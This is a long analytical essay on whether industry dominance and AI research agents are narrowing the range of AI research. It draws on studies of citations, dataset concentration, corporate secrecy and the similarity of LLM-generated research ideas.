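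The American names may be out of date. In newer conference data, *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the companies with the most joint papers were Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba, and the universities with the most were Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references in AI papers back to 1950. Frank wrote in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that industrial laboratories were overtaking universities as the hubs of the field, and that scientific impact was becoming less diverse. The shift towards industry therefore began before the boom in LLMs.

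Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Frank and colleagues also report less reliance on psychology and cognitive science. This looks like a loss of variety, and it fits the history of a field that gave up imitating human thought, but the field's growth could also explain it. A young field has little work of its own to cite. As it grows, its researchers can find more of what they need in its own papers, so the share of references to other disciplines will fall even if their interests stay as broad.

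Social scientists also did not cite AI research in proportion to its growth, and they were particularly unlikely to cite work from industry. Frank worries that the social effects of AI systems could therefore go unnoticed until companies release the systems.

### Who makes the datasets

An organisation can also influence a field by building the datasets on which other researchers test their methods. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied dataset use in 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a text. The data came from Papers With Code, a site run by Facebook's AI researchers where people listed papers, datasets and results. For each task, the team calculated the Gini coefficient of dataset use, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

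The paper found that the Gini coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The median task reached 0.60, close to the 0.63 for income inequality in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

A shortage of datasets does not explain this. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were built for that task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for about 58% of use. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their methods on a dataset designed for it. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch says a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one because reviewers will recognise it.

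Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use, and most of the twelve ranked that high because of one or two datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 10% of language datasets and 5% of vision datasets had as many papers as all the others combined. Both findings use data from Papers With Code, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

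An institution that builds a popular dataset decides what counts as a good example of the problem, and may have its own reasons for caring about that problem. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues did not test whether such institutions change what others study. They did find researchers using datasets built for other tasks, which suggests that a dataset builder's influence has some limits. For example, ImageNet's makers intended it for recognising and locating objects, but other researchers used it to develop systems that generate images.

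Some of the concentration has practical causes. Good datasets can cost millions of dollars, and few organisations have records from self-driving cars. These figures end in 2021, so they do not show who controls the benchmarks for current LLMs.

### Industry's position now

Industry appears to dominate AI research if one counts models, but its share looks modest if one counts papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, based on criteria such as record performance, historical importance and many citations, so the list favours expensive systems over cheap new ideas.

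Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68% of the total in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5%. Universities also lead even in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies. Both groups averaged about eight papers per institution, but output varied much more among companies, and Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

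Computing power explains much of the difference between the two counts. Industry has trained the models that used the most computation. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it breaks this down by chip designer, not by user, so it doesn't give industry's share. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an older budget comparison, in which the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

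Researchers have also moved to industry. The share of new computer science PhDs specialising in AI who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to an article on the website of UAEH, a Mexican university, about a 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Academia and industry had fairly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s, Eastwood reports in an article on the same study for MIT's business school. The study's main finding is that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*.

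Companies are less dominant among the models that people download and adapt. Google and Meta once accounted for most downloads of the leading models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but now account for a relatively small share. Other groups, including online communities, have taken their place.

### Research that companies do not publish

These counts leave out research that companies keep private, and companies appear to be keeping more of it private than they used to. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, compared with about half in 2020. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary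 on the Stanford report.

Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but six of the top 100 in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of their important work, or they may be writing more of it with universities. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, one more than all companies wrote without outside partners. The 2024 ranking could also change as citations accumulate. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside a company can count the papers its researchers decided not to write.

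Unpublished work could make the field narrower or broader than it looks. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers, divided equally among ten topics, one of which is LLMs. Companies also complete 500 projects of similar size in secret. The published papers alone give an effective number of topics of 10. If all 500 secret projects are about LLMs, the number for all the work combined is 5. If the companies divide them equally among five topics that nobody else studies, it is 15.

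Klinger and colleagues expected undisclosed company research to be more applied, and thought that including it would have lowered the diversity they measured. That seems plausible for companies selling similar products. But a company also has good reason to publish routine improvements and hide an unusual idea that gives it an advantage, which would make the secret work more varied. A company may also suppress criticism of its technology. Klinger and colleagues describe how Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of LLMs, a dispute that ended with the dismissal of two of its leading ethics researchers.

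Secrecy harms research even if the hidden work is varied. Several companies may explore the same dead end because none of them publishes its failures, and outsiders can't combine their own ideas with ones they have never seen. Paper counts give a student's experiment the same weight as a training run that costs many millions of dollars. If we measured spending instead, the field would probably look much more concentrated than it does in any of these studies.

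The gap in published research affects recent trends more than older ones. If companies have stopped publishing much of their LLM research, recent papers will understate how much of the field's effort goes into LLMs. The field could then still be narrowing even if the diversity of published papers held steady.

### Leading or following

Companies may simply be good at recognising promising research. AlexNet, which set off the rush to deep learning, came from the University of Toronto. DeepMind and Facebook became prominent on arXiv only in the mid-2010s, after that rush had begun. Industry's share of AI research nearly doubled during the 2010s, yet the field's diversity rose for much of that decade, which suggests that more industry involvement does not automatically reduce variety.

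A company can make an idea more attractive to others by taking it up. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, began at Cornell in the 2000s, but Google's resources helped make it popular. Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google later used the company's speech and image data to show how well distillation worked in neural networks. Companies also start new directions themselves. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of the two sectors, which found that papers from industry teams were more likely to be both highly cited and disruptive.

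Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that companies caused any narrowing. They suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies, and institutions that collaborate closely with companies, to see whether their topics change. Even if the topics did change, there would be some doubt about whether the companies were the cause, because a researcher who already wants to work on LLMs has a reason to join a company that builds them. It would be more convincing to allocate industry grants or computing time partly by lottery and compare what the winners and losers studied afterwards.

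Companies can influence the direction of research even without citations or collaboration. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that university groups can still study efficient methods and smaller models, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems. The same limit applies to testing a neglected method against deep learning at a large scale. Few groups outside companies can now afford that test, so companies have a large say in whether the convergence on deep learning continues, even if they did not start it.

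## What automation is expected to do to the range of research

The companies that can afford experiments on that scale are also handing a growing part of their research to AI agents. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates for different kinds of work ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

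The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

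People still choose most research directions. The September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of OpenAI's agents by stage of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This may be changing, though. OpenAI's researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents that only carry out people's ideas affect the range of research by making some kinds of work easier, but agents that choose what to study affect it directly.

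### Why automation might narrow the field

LLMs learn about research mostly from what researchers have published, and in AI that literature already leans heavily towards deep learning. *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a statistics paper with some remarks on its authors' use of AI, notes that models are not trained on the failed ideas, rejected grants and abandoned notebooks that help to train a scientist. Models may therefore learn which methods succeeded but not how close the others came to succeeding.

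The argument that agents learning from a narrow literature would make research narrower depends on those agents favouring common ideas more strongly than people do. Suppose 70% of papers are on one topic and 10% on each of three others. Agents that drew their ideas in the same proportions would leave the field as it was. But suppose each agent drafts two ideas independently in those proportions and goes ahead only if both are on the same topic. The chance that both are on a given topic is the square of that topic's share, so the dominant topic would get 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 94%, of the new work. The effective number of topics, calculated from Shannon entropy, would fall from 2.6 to 1.3. If the next generation of agents learned only from that work and followed the same rule, the dominant topic's share would reach 99.9%.

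Agents also do very well when a program can score their results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test, given to each new model, of how much it can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Even Anthropic's demonstration of open-ended research had a score. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the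 result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

If scored problems become ten times cheaper to study and others do not, researchers will have a strong reason to switch to scored problems. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call the result a "monoculture of knowing", in which one way of asking and answering questions pushes out the others. They compare it to the spread of online studies in social science. Because questionnaires are easy to put online, researchers came to rely more on what people say about themselves and less on measuring what they do. Messeri and Crockett also warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. A rapid increase in new results would make this mistake hard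 to notice.

The questionnaire example makes the mechanism believable, but Messeri and Crockett's argument fits AI research less well than it fits anthropology. They worry most about quantitative work displacing qualitative work, and AI research is already overwhelmingly quantitative. In AI, automation is more likely to displace theory and questions about safety or fairness that nobody has found a good way to score. OpenAI's figures also suggest that ease of scoring only partly determines where agents succeed. Agents did badly at writing code that serves a model, even though the speed of that code is easy to measure.

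Messeri and Crockett call the loss of people with different backgrounds and training a "monoculture of knowers". Researchers who studied under different supervisors bring different habits to the same problem, while copies of one model differ mainly because of their instructions and chance.

An experiment at the company Weco AI shows how similar agents' work can become. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another research agent and keep the versions that did best on a set of tasks. They then gave two of the improved versions the unfamiliar task of improving the core of a weather forecasting model. In all three runs, both versions found the same family of changes, with almost identical gains. The original agent and one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years found a comparable solution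 in at most one run, and their other solutions varied widely.

The rewriting changed only the code around the underlying model, so agents can become more alike without any change to the model. But these agents became alike by finding a good solution more reliably. The result comes from one task, one score and three runs, and could be a small case of converging on what works. It would be more worrying if agents became equally uniform in choosing which problems to study.

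In *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture* (2026), Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden argue that the social and behavioural sciences have already begun to narrow. They describe AI increasingly dominating conferences, journals and funding calls, and academics rebranding themselves as AI researchers. Much of this comes from studying AI rather than using it, so it could narrow those sciences even if no one in them used an AI agent. Traberg and colleagues see the narrowing as a feedback loop that people can still interrupt.

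Who owns the agents could add to these pressures. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, or about $530,000 over 220 working days. Few university groups could pay that for each member. If most researchers rent agents from the same few companies, those companies' training choices will affect all of their work at once. A blind spot in a popular model could spread to much of the field, far beyond the few students who would pick one up from a supervisor.

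### Why automation might widen it

Automation lets researchers try more ideas, including ones that nobody would have spent a year on. A researcher who can finish a project in a month with agents can take more chances, but she may not take them on neglected methods. If a dozen projects on the dominant method would each bring her more credit than one on a neglected method, she will do those dozen first. A laboratory could go from ten projects a year, one of them on a neglected method, to a hundred, five of them on neglected methods. It would then do five times as much work on neglected methods, but their share of its projects would fall from 10% to 5%.

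Anthropic says its staff are "covering a broader surface" and using Claude for work that would not have happened otherwise. Its main example is more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. This shows that people attempt more when the work takes less of their time, but clearing a backlog of repairs is very different from reviving an abandoned line of research.

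Agents might be particularly useful for such revivals, because the field loses working software and practical skill when it drops a method. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Many old methods have no usable code to start from, so reviving them would be harder. Agents also save labour but not computing power, so they could make a small test of a neglected method very cheap, but a full-scale test against deep learning would still be expensive.

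Another reason for hope is that agents have no careers to protect. An agent doesn't need a record score to get a job, and it loses nothing by spending a month on an idea that fails. But whoever funds that month may lose something, and as long as people choose the goals and benefit from the results, their incentives will still influence what agents work on. Training may also make agents prefer safe, conventional ideas, much as a careerist would.

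Coordination could be a larger advantage. If ten agents each pick one of ten directions at random, they cover about 6.5 on average. A coordinator that assigns one agent to each direction covers all ten. Competing human researchers crowd into the best problems partly because none of them bears the harm this does to the others, as Hopenhayn and Squintani's model describes. A company that owns all the agents does bear that harm, so the concentrated ownership that critics fear could reduce duplication. This works only inside one company, though, because three companies might each spread their agents over the same ten directions.

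Finally, a model can combine work from fields whose members rarely read each other. Jamshid Sourati and the sociologist James Evans have developed this idea furthest. In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), they built models that use data on which scientists have worked on which concepts, as well as the content of their papers. A discovery often links two concepts that nobody had connected, and someone is more likely to make that link if researchers already have experience of both. The models can therefore predict which discoveries people are about to make.

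Sourati and Evans then tuned the models to do the reverse and look for "alien" hypotheses, links that seem scientifically promising but that few people are in a position to see. According to their later paper, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), such hypotheses avoid the topics that get the most attention and outperform published discoveries. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes this kind of AI as a "cultural alien" whose ideas are unfamiliar to human scientists but still understandable.

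This is good evidence that AI can widen a search, but the widening came from a deliberate choice. The same models could also help scientists reach the discoveries they were already heading for. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* notes that AI for science typically ignores how scientists are distributed, and an agent without that information can't deliberately avoid areas where many scientists already work. Evans holds that current use of AI tools is narrowing science, based on a study of 41.3 million papers that he describes in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. That is compatible with AI being able to widen a search, because his finding is about how scientists use AI now rather than how they could use it.

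### Uniform and tailored advice

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to find out when AI advice helps a scientific community and when it makes everyone too similar. Each simulated team has a strategy made up of N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to adopt a certain method of analysis. The value of a strategy is the average contribution of its decisions:

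f = (1/N) Σ φᵢ

The contribution φᵢ of decision i depends on that decision and on K others. If K is 0, a team can improve each decision separately. If K is large, a team can get stuck with a mediocre strategy because changing any one decision makes it worse, even though a very different combination would be much better. Teams can copy a more successful neighbour, try a change within their own speciality or ask an AI system, which can advise on only some of the decisions.

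The results depend on how separate the decisions that AI can help with are from the rest. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this by ρ, the fraction of dependencies that stay within each group of decisions, counting each decision's dependence on itself. If every decision depends on itself, three others in its own group and one in the other group, ρ is 4/5.

AI that recommended the same best practice to everyone helped only when the two groups were largely separate and teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Tailoring the advice to each team's other decisions made it useful in a wider range of conditions and could also increase diversity, whereas choosing at random among several good recommendations did not widen that range.

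A simulation can't show which of these conditions hold in AI research. AI research may be more exposed than the simulated communities, because most of its decisions are about code, data and training, where agents can already help. Teams would then have fewer decisions that agents don't influence, and so fewer ways to stay different. But an agent that reads a team's code and notes can tailor its advice with little extra effort, as long as the team has written down what matters. Fazelpour and colleagues stress that much of this knowledge is tacit, and that tailored advice works only if institutions develop ways to record it.

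### If there is little variety left to lose

Automation might also hardly change the range of research, because agents would take over work that thousands of people already do in much the same way. Most language processing papers now involve LLMs, and many report small changes to a standard recipe. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart.

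This argument is plausible for the average paper but weaker for the exceptions. Suppose 95% of a field works on one approach and the other 5% is divided equally among ten alternatives. The effective number of approaches (1 divided by the Herfindahl index) is about 1.1. If automation eliminated all ten alternatives, it would fall only to 1.0, although the field would have lost ten of its eleven approaches. When a field is already narrow, a small drop in some measures can therefore accompany an important loss. Backpropagation, for example, once depended on a similarly small group.

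The argument therefore holds only if the remaining alternatives are unimportant, or so few that almost nothing would be lost, and neither is obviously true. LLMs still accounted for a minority of all machine learning papers in the latest counts. A growing number of researchers also consider language models a dead end and want new architectures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. They may be wrong, but their work is what automation could crowd out.

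Automation could also reduce the variety of approaches within a topic, and counting topics would not measure that loss. Two hundred copies of one agent may try only a few solutions to a problem, whereas two hundred people may try many because they have different training.

### Where evidence could decide

These expectations differ on several points that researchers could test.

- Within a given research area, do agents' ideas resemble each other more than people's do? A smaller distance between the agents' ideas would support the case for narrowing, and a larger one the case for widening. If the distances were about equal, automation would probably change little within an area.

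- Which areas do agents pick when nobody assigns one? Comparing their choices with those of human researchers from the same year would show whether they concentrate more heavily on popular topics.

- Can a coordinator make agents more varied without making their ideas much worse? If separate assignments or a mix of different models brought agents above the human baseline, narrowing would be a result of how people use them, not a fixed property of the technology. It would then matter whether companies actually use them that way.

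- What do researchers do with the labour they save? A funder could allocate agent time by lottery and count the winners' and losers' later projects outside the dominant approach. The case for widening predicts that such projects will make up a larger share of the winners' work, not just that there will be more of them.

- Does the advantage of scored problems last? Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, with another copy of Claude as the judge. If agents become equally useful on problems without a clear score, one of the main reasons to expect narrowing will disappear. If the gap persists, researchers should gradually move towards whatever a program can grade.

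- Do small lines of research survive? The number of active researchers and working programs in each neglected approach would show this better than an average over the whole field. If these groups shrink faster where agents do more of the work, there was something left to lose. If agents can rebuild an abandoned method from old papers in a few weeks, losing it for a while may not matter much.

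## How varied AI-assisted and AI-generated research is

Studies have usually found that AI agents' ideas are more alike than human papers on the same subject. Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas by pairing five agent frameworks with five LLMs in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each run started from five related papers in one area, published between 2020 and 2025. Four frameworks could also search for other papers, but only ones that already existed when the starting papers came out. The fifth gave the LLM only the five papers and asked for one novel idea.

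### Agents and people in the same area

Two agent ideas from the same area were on average 0.554 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.599 for two human papers, so the agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out. Tang and Yang also measured how far ideas moved from the starting papers and what share of the field's most common keywords in the following year the ideas covered. The gaps in the table are the agents' figure minus the people's.

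| Measure | Agents | People | Gap in computer science | Gap in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between ideas in one area | 0.554 | 0.599 | −0.032 | +0.008 |
| Mean distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | −6.8 points | −10.1 points |

Agents' ideas were more spread out than people's in only one of the twelve fields, mathematics, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The gaps in spread for the twelve fields average about −0.030, while the overall comparison gives −0.045, so Tang and Yang probably calculated the two differently. The field figures are more useful for comparing fields than for judging the size of the gap.

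Using several LLMs made ideas only slightly more varied. Ideas from two different LLMs were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap. More elaborate frameworks didn't help much either. Ideas from the simplest framework were 0.546 apart, compared with 0.570 for ResearchAgent, whose ideas were the most varied.

Ideas can also move away from known work and still resemble each other, as they did in a framework called Agent Laboratory. In it, a simulated postdoc and a simulated PhD student discuss a plan and are told to come up with an idea unlike anything seen before. Of all the frameworks' ideas, theirs were the furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but also the most like each other, at 0.541. The instructions may explain both results, because the agents are also told to specify which machine learning models to use, even if the subject is chemistry or sociology. Plans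 that all include a machine learning experiment will differ from the starting papers and resemble each other, and a better prompt could make them more varied.

The distance from the starting papers is harder to interpret than the distance between ideas. For the human ideas, Tang and Yang used later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. Researchers sometimes cite a paper only for a dataset or a passing remark, so some of these later papers were probably not meant to continue the same line of work. The agents had to base their ideas on the papers they were given. Some of the gap between 0.322 and 0.410 may therefore come from this difference in task.

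Covering fewer of next year's common keywords doesn't in itself make the agents' research narrow. They would have scored low if they had revived neglected methods, and higher if they had all rushed to the topics that people were about to make popular, which would have made the field more concentrated. But they also stayed close to their starting papers, so they probably weren't exploring distant areas that people had missed. The LLMs may even have seen some of the later papers in training, which should have raised their scores.

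In computer science, the human papers nearest to the agents' ideas were also cited less than those nearest to people's later work, and this gap was the largest among the twelve fields. It is weak evidence about the ideas' value, because a human paper's citations have a correlation of only about 0.16 with those of its neighbours.

One set of starting papers dealt with neural networks that link distant parts of a graph. From these, the five frameworks, all using the same LLM, produced ideas named PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. Four of the ideas combined polynomials from one starting paper with a technique from another. GraphMamba instead brought in a state space model.

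An earlier version of the study looked only at AI research, using 2,140 sets of starting papers from 19 areas at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and four of the frameworks. The research question already appeared in the starting papers for 85.1% of the ideas, and the technical method for 62.6%. Agents were about two and a half times as likely to introduce a new method as a new question. This fits the worry that agents will mostly elaborate on problems people have already chosen. But many human papers also apply a new method to a known question, so it is hard to say how unusual 85.1% is without the same figure for people.

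### Mixing agents' ideas with people's

Ideas that are very similar to each other can still add variety to a field. If every agent worked on the same neglected method, the agents' ideas would be nearly identical but very different from everyone else's. Suppose agents produce a fraction f of the ideas in an area. The mean distance between two ideas picked at random is then

D = (1 − f)² D_HH + 2f(1 − f) D_HA + f² D_AA

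Here D_HH is the mean distance between two human ideas, D_AA between two agent ideas, and D_HA between a human idea and an agent idea. When f is small, hardly any pairs consist of two agent ideas, so adding agents changes D by about 2f(D_HA − D_HH). A small share of agent work therefore widens the area if agents' ideas are, on average, further from human ideas than human ideas are from each other, however similar the agents' ideas are to one another.

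The table uses Tang and Yang's figures for D_HH and D_AA, with two invented values for D_HA.

| Agents' share of ideas (f) | D if D_HA is 0.58 (invented) | D if D_HA is 0.62 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.602 |
| 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

If D_HA is 0.62, agents widen the area slightly until they produce about a quarter of its ideas. The mean distance then falls, and it drops below the human baseline once the agents' share passes 48%. If D_HA is 0.58, the area narrows from the start.

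The lower value is close to the worst possible case. In large samples, 2D_HA − D_HH − D_AA equals the squared distance between the average human embedding and the average agent embedding. Because a squared distance can't be negative, D_HA can't be lower than the average of D_HH and D_AA, which is about 0.577 here. Agents would therefore narrow the ideas only modestly. If they wrote half of the ideas, mixing alone would reduce the mean distance by at most 4%, and if they wrote all of them, it would fall by 7.5%.

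A higher D can be misleading. If agents all made the same odd proposal, D would rise at first, even though they had added only one idea. The calculation also covers only one area, so it would miss any crowding of agents into the same few areas.

The formula also holds the three distances fixed, but they would probably change, because later agents will learn from a literature that earlier agents helped write. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites several studies in which models lost more of their diversity after training on text from other models. Its own experiments tested LLMs' answers about climate change, not research ideas, so the size of the effect in research is unknown. If the effect carries over to research, D_AA will fall with each generation of agents, and the figures in the table will be too optimistic.

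People's ideas may also become more alike as they take suggestions from the same LLMs. In the example with D_HA at 0.62, agents that write 10% of the ideas raise the mean distance from 0.599 to 0.602. But if D_HH fell by 1% because people had borrowed from agents, the mean distance would be 0.597, slightly below the original 0.599. When agents write only a small share of the ideas, their influence on human researchers could therefore affect variety more than the ideas they add.

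### The kinds of idea that LLMs propose

Reviewers who judge ideas one at a time can't tell whether the ideas are alike. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review both human and LLM ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel. But when Si and colleagues looked for duplicates among 4,000 generated ideas, they concluded that LLM agents' ideas lacked diversity. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that every agent could have an excellent novelty score while the community's pool of ideas shrinks.

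Research ideas on very different subjects can still share the same motivation and kind of method. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared human and LLM ideas on both. They took 11,683 papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the journal *Nature Communications*, and for each one identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. They then gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to nine LLMs and asked each for a new idea. Finally, an LLM sorted the ideas from the papers and the nine LLMs into seven categories of motivation and seven of method. On a test set, its sorting agreed closely with that of two of the researchers.

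| | People | Nine LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas whose reason is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of reasons, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The effective numbers follow from the entropies that Chen and colleagues report. By this measure, the difference between people and LLMs is much larger than the 7.5% in Tang and Yang's study, especially in the reasons for doing the research. The LLMs seem to vary their subjects more than how they find something to work on. To compare two of the LLMs with people more closely, Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence and sorted the sentences by their main verb. "Integrate" accounted for 34.2% of the two LLMs' ideas and 2.35% of people's. People more often picked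 out one faulty part of a method and changed it, with "replace" accounting for 9.13% of their ideas and 0.92% of the LLMs'.

The task itself may have encouraged the LLMs to combine papers. Chen and colleagues gave them six abstracts and told them to find research gaps across the papers, which naturally invites connecting them. Human authors had no such instruction and could start from a failed experiment or a colleague's complaint, then find most of the related papers afterwards. The preference for combining remained when Chen and colleagues tried other prompts, but they always supplied a small set of papers. In a smaller test, two LLMs summarised the full papers instead of reading abstracts, and their ideas moved slightly further from the human pattern.

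The human figures also combine the work of thousands of research teams, while each LLM is a single source, so one laboratory might look as narrow as one LLM. Comparing thousands of teams with one LLM is still right if one LLM ends up serving thousands of teams. Using all nine LLMs would not add much variety, because they all favoured the same recipe. For the same set of earlier studies, ideas from two unrelated LLMs, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a cosine similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to the Qwen3-8B idea and 0.78 to the DeepSeek-V4-Flash idea.

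These similarities can't show whether LLMs would widen a field, because the mixing formula also requires the distance between two people's ideas, and Chen and colleagues had only one human idea for each set of earlier studies. Measuring that distance would mean giving the same studies to many researchers who had not seen the resulting paper.

An LLM's research proposals can each be good and still be too similar to one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than people's for naming a precise problem and avoiding generic phrases, but their reasons and methods were much less varied.

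### Whether reasoning helps

Many newer LLMs are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long intermediate text before they answer. This may help them get past the first obvious idea. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 LLMs summaries of the background and puzzle behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them to propose hypotheses. Reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses for the same paper than non-reasoning models, whose hypotheses were very similar.

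Bao, Wu and colleagues also sent each paper's authors five of the hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists returned usable ratings. The finding about range comes from embeddings of the hypotheses, not from the ratings. The study found no robust difference in range between reasoning models and people, but this doesn't establish that reasoning models match the human baseline.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect when they switched on reasoning in two models. In Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and the effective number of reasons fell from 3.6 to 2.5. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 52.2% to 59.1%.

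Both results can be right, since one study measured how far apart hypotheses were and the other counted kinds of idea. An LLM that reasons for longer might connect more remote things but still propose a connection every time. The studies also differ in design. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off within each LLM, but they tested only two LLMs. Bao, Wu and colleagues compared five reasoning models with nineteen others, which may also have differed in age and training. The safest conclusion is that reasoning can widen the content of ideas but has not been shown to widen their form.

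Bao, Wu and colleagues found that people seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Every LLM they tested proposed them even less often, including systems that could search the web. They suspect that this is because null results are scarce in the published literature. Their study left out computer science, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of ideas about AI. The equivalent there might be a paper showing that a popular technique makes no difference, which could help a field drop an unhelpful habit.

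### When people use AI

People still choose most of the AI ideas that reach the literature, and they could restore some of the lost variety by ignoring the obvious suggestions. But the scientists surveyed by Bao, Wu and colleagues were more willing to adopt an idea if it resembled their own work, even though they rated such ideas as less novel. They also gave more weight to whether an idea was probably true than to whether it was new. If researchers choose AI suggestions this way, a model that offers a wider range may not make their work much more varied.

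An LLM may also give several people the same suggestion. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an LLM generated research directions for 24 researchers in efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding. Four of them got a direction closely matching someone else's. A group of 24 contains only 276 pairs, while a community of 10,000 contains about 50 million, so near-duplicates could be much more common in a real field. But human researchers also duplicate each other's ideas, and the pilot does not show whether LLMs make this more frequent.

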